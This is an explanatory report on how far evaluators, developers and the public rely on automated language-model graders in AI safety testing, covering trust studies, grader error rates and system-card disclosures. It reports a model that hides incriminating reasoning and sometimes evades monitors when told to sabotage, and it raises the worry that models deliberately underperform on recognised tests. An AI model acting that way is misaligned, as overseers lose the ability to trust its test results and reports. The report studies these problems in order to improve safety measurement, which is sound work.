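The evaluation team is the first to decide whether to rely on a safety grader's verdicts. The developer then decides whether the reported rate of unsafe responses is low enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside auditors and regulators mostly see a report of the results, while the public sees headlines.

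For the evaluation team, accepting the verdict means using scores that nobody has checked. For the developer and the regulator, it means acting on the reported rate, and for the public, it means believing that the model is as safe as the developer claims.

No published experiment appears to have measured how readily people accept automated graders in safety evaluations, for instance by showing them the same verdicts labeled as coming from a human or a machine. The closest evidence comes from small studies of people who build or check language-model graders for other purposes. Applying the findings from courts and classrooms to safety evaluations is therefore an inference.

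### How do practitioners treat language-model graders?

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models as they set up automated checks. In the standard task, a model had picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Participants marked some of its outputs good or bad. A tool proposed checks, either short programs or prompts for a language-model grader, and selected those that best matched the marks. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that the checks matched their marks. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8.

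Five of the nine found the language-model checks harder to trust than the programs, because they could edit a program more easily. This looks more like the wish for control that also mattered in the dating experiment than algorithm aversion, since both kinds of check were automated. Five participants also thought that software judged some criteria, such as word count, better than they did. Their trust varied with the criterion, as it would if it followed perceived accuracy. The participants had volunteered because they were interested in who validates the validators, so they may have been more sceptical than most practitioners.

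Some of the low ratings came from participants' uncertainty about their own standards. Two participants at first failed any output that included anything other than proper nouns, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. It changes the reference labels, so a grader's measured accuracy can change even if the grader doesn't. A safety team that revises its rubric after reading some responses has the same problem and must relabel the responses it has already checked.

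*Evalet* (2025) tested whether practitioners are better at judging a grader when its verdicts are easier to check. Ten people with experience of language models reviewed a grader's scores for short horror stories and advertisements. One version of the interface showed an overall score and a justification for each text, while the other showed separate ratings and short reasons for individual passages. Both versions drew on the same evaluations. Participants found an average of 3.4 problems with the grader's verdicts in the passage version and 2.3 in the overall version.

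The researchers explicitly asked the ten participants to look for mistakes in the grading, but some trusted the grader's overall scores without looking closely. One reported moving on if a text scored 100% and the one-line summary seemed sensible. Another ignored the grader's explanations entirely out of distrust. Seven of the ten used the scores to choose which texts to read, whether or not they trusted the scores.

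The two studies had nineteen participants in total, too few to establish how common these reactions are, and none of the participants was judging safety. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, still treats as a research question how development teams decide when to rely on automated evaluation.

### Does accuracy count for more when the judged party is a model?

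Acceptance of an automated judge should depend more on perceived accuracy in a safety evaluation than in court, because fewer other considerations apply. In the robot-court bail experiment, beliefs that an algorithm understood the defendant less well and gave him less of a voice accounted for about 14% of the gap in fairness ratings. Those beliefs should matter little in a safety evaluation, since few people would think that a language model under test deserves a hearing. There is also no defendant who might hope for mercy from a human judge.

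But parties other than the tested model also have a stake in the result. A bad result can delay a product, so its developer will want to know the reasons and have a chance to contest mistakes. People an unsafe model might harm also have a stake, though they usually have no part in the evaluation. They may want somebody to answer for a decision to release the model, which an automated grader can't do. Accountability could matter even more here than in court, because a wrong result can affect many people.

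A developer and a regulator who use different rubrics can also disagree about the same grader's accuracy. There are fewer reasons for d to be negative in safety evaluations than in court, but d need not be zero.

### Are specialists more likely to accept too much?

Evaluators choose language-model graders because they are fast and cheap, and the realistic alternative is often a much smaller evaluation. The equation for acceptance has no term for cost, so a team's use of a grader is weak evidence of how accurate the team believes it is.

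Researchers in other fields have kept graders with modest accuracy. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used one to judge suggestions for improving software interfaces. At first the grader had a false-positive rate of 43%. Adding a sentence that told it to be conservative raised its kappa with the majority of human votes from 0.40 to 0.48, compared with an average of 0.72 between pairs of human experts. The paper calls the grader "a practical proxy for human preference" because it reaches about two thirds of the agreement between experts. That may be good enough for comparing design suggestions, but in a safety evaluation with few unsafe responses, even a 5% false-positive rate can double the reported rate of unsafe responses.

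A check against human judgment can also be too small to justify much confidence. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five experts to each pair. The grader agreed with 68% of their individual judgments, with a confidence interval of 54% to 80%. It agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of agreement from about 44% to 97%. The experts agreed with each other even less often than with the grader, which supports the grader but also shows how uncertain the reference labels were.

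People may also accept a model's verdicts while they are supposed to be checking them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in conversations about health and local problems. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. In the main dataset, only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed were chosen by a majority of the workers who saw no suggestions. Among workers who saw them, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. One of these groups knew that the suggestions came from an AI, and there was no sign that this put them off, although no group saw the same suggestions attributed to a person.

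The themes were subjective and the workers weren't experts. Safety specialists might be less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, especially when a response contains an obviously dangerous instruction. A suggestion is more likely to change the decision when the response is borderline.

There is good evidence that specialists can also distrust machines. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' forecasting experiment gave little weight to an algorithm's advice, though they discounted human advice too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o mark language models' answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. GPT-4o gave consistently higher scores than the human examining committee and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee had found. The researchers concluded that it was too unreliable to mark such work alone. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters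 for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) similarly calls for checking automated graders against physicians' assessments before using them to compare medical models at scale. Both objections concern accuracy, so a better grader could meet them.

However, people can still rely on a grader they distrust. The Greek teachers discussed earlier under human review thought poorly of AI marking, but they corrected its harsh marks less than a colleague's. The practitioners in the *Evalet* study let the scores direct their reading even if they didn't trust those scores. A safety team under pressure to finish an evaluation has similar reasons to rely on a grader it doubts. Excessive acceptance therefore seems the more likely error among specialists, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

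### What if nobody sees the grader's mistakes?

Like the programming students, evaluators who read only the flagged responses see only one kind of grader error. They see safe responses that the grader wrongly flagged, but not unsafe ones that it cleared. The students could see the errors that hurt them, whereas these evaluators miss the more dangerous kind.

Practitioners seem to check graders this way. Eight of the nine people in Shankar and colleagues' study mainly looked at the outputs that a check had failed, to see whether it had been too strict. Only one went through the outputs row by row to see whether the checks had missed bad ones.

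Reading only the outputs that fail automated checks can miss most of the bad ones. In a separate test, the researchers used their tool to select checks for information that a model had extracted from medical calls. The checks wrongly failed about six good outputs, a tenth of all the good ones. They failed only about nine of the 27 bad outputs, so someone who read only the failed outputs would never have seen the other 18.

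A developer also has more incentive to look for wrongly flagged responses, which make its model look less safe than it is, than for missed unsafe responses, which make it look safer. Much the same is true of filters on models already in use. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it is working to reduce the false-positive rate of its classifiers. Customers will complain when their harmless requests are blocked, but someone who gets a dangerous request past the filter is unlikely to report the error.

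Unlike students, evaluators can see every response and pay people to read the ones the grader cleared, but finding the grader's mistakes this way is expensive. In the hypothetical evaluation from the previous section, 40 of the 9,160 cleared responses were unsafe, so a person who read 500 cleared responses chosen at random would find about two unsafe ones.

Some students wrote answers to suit software they imagined was counting keywords, and a tested model may likewise make its misbehaviour harder to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes measuring how often the model reasons about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it. It also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating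 information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

The number of flags alone can't establish that Astra behaves better than Sol. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags for the same amount of misbehaviour. The improvement may well be real, because OpenAI found the evasion largely in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, and its other evaluations also suggest that Astra is better behaved.

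### Would the public trust an AI that tests AI?

Some people may reject any arrangement in which one AI tests another, however accurate the grader. In the equation, they would have a large negative d. The robot-court experiments support this only indirectly, because their participants were reacting to an algorithm that decided a person's fate.

Part of the objection may be about accuracy. People may suspect, with some reason, that a model will grade similar models leniently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and scored them more favourably. An evaluator can reduce this risk by using a grader from a different developer, as the researchers who studied software interfaces did. If people still object after learning that the grader is independent and accurate, perceived accuracy can't be the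 reason.

Most members of the public will never read a safety report and will depend on people who do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Google's 217-page safety and security report in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and complained of "scores and results where I had no way to tell what they meant". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), his review of a later OpenAI system card, he worried that the model could recognise tests and might deliberately underperform on them. One blogger doesn't represent the public, but neither of his complaints is about machine grading. His worry about underperformance would apply even if people had graded every response perfectly, because a grader can judge only what the model did during the test.

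Rankings by outside organisations can leave the same gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and varied work with external testers. More evaluations can reveal more kinds of danger, but they don't show that the graders are accurate, especially if the same grader scores many of them.

Public acceptance could also be fragile. In the loan experiment, participants rated the model clearly below the analyst only after the first mistake. One widely reported case of a grader clearing a dangerous response might have a similar effect. Developers might then be tempted to reassure people by announcing that humans review the results, which could raise acceptance even if the review is nominal.

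### What do developers and evaluators disclose about their graders?

*STREAM* is a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts. If a language model graded the test, the report must at least name that model, describe its instructions and state whether anybody compared its scores with those of human experts or another grader. For full credit, the report must also give a measure of agreement and say whether the comparison covered all responses or only some. A developer that made no comparison can still get full credit by briefly explaining why, because the standard is for reporting, not for the quality of the test.

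In the standard's model wording, three experts with doctorates in microbiology grade a random 10% of the responses (192 of 1,920), and their scores have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the grader's. Readers learn who checked the grader and on how much material, but not whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting two points from every score would leave it unchanged. A high score on these tests means that the model has dangerous knowledge, so a grader that is too strict would make the model look safer.

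OpenAI's Astra card reports success rates for its tests of safe responses and jailbreaks, with 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare these scores with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. This warning is useful and fits the evidence that a grader's accuracy is specific to its version. But the sections reporting these tests don't give the graders' error rates. The confidence intervals presumably account for the limited number of prompts but not for the chance that the grader misjudged the responses.

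The missing figure matters even for an excellent result. According to the card, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attempts, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The failure rate is therefore 0.21%. If a grader produced this figure, its wrong flags can't amount to more than 0.21% of all attempts, so false positives are a small problem here. The number of missed failures could be larger. Since the failures that the grader catches can't outnumber its flags,

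true failure rate ≤ reported failure rate / sensitivity

The true failure rate is at most 0.23% if sensitivity is 90%, but it could be as high as 1.05%, five times the reported rate, if sensitivity is only 20%.

Readers can take small differences between models at face value only if the scoring is equally accurate for each model. In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 did, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Anthropic also claims that Opus 5 had the best results to date on its automated audit of behaviour, ahead of several earlier models.

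The older *Grok 4 model card* (xAI, 2025) describes the grader in its refusal tests only as "another model". The tests used thousands of harmful requests in several languages, including Japanese. In the later government test, Japanese was one of the two languages in which graders and human experts disagreed most, so a single overall accuracy figure would not have been enough for readers to interpret the Grok 4 results.

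RAND's comparison of grading methods is more informative, since it reports the graders' errors. RAND also made its code public, so outsiders can rerun the analysis. But that study was designed to evaluate graders, whereas a system card covers hundreds of other results. It is fairer to expect a card to include a short table of error rates for each important grader, with details in an appendix.

### What would justify accepting a reported rate?

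A reader first needs both of the grader's error rates. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of responses were unsafe, but in the human-checked sample the grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses and missed 10% of unsafe ones. Correcting for these errors gives a true rate of about 1.1%.

The same reader needs separate results for atypical outputs, such as responses to a new kind of jailbreak or in a less common language. If an evaluation consists mainly of such responses and the grader catches only 50% of the unsafe ones, the corrected rate is about 2.0%. The reported figure is 2% either way. Developers can't test a grader on every kind of response that may appear later, but they can state which kinds they tested. It would also help if graders could pass unfamiliar responses to a person instead of judging them. According to the German clinical study, it is unclear whether automated graders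 can recognise when they lack a sufficient basis for a verdict.

The number of unsafe responses in the human-checked sample matters more than the sample's size. If 4% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 192 contains about eight. A grader that catches seven of those eight might have a true sensitivity anywhere from 47% to almost 100%. Evaluators can get a more precise estimate with little extra work by adding responses they already know are unsafe. But those responses may be easier to recognise than the ones the grader misses in practice, so evaluators should report where they came from. They should also report how many responses were drawn from those the grader flagged and how many from those it cleared.

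Finally, the people who label the sample shouldn't see the grader's verdicts first. Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect of seeing a model's suggestions using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons.
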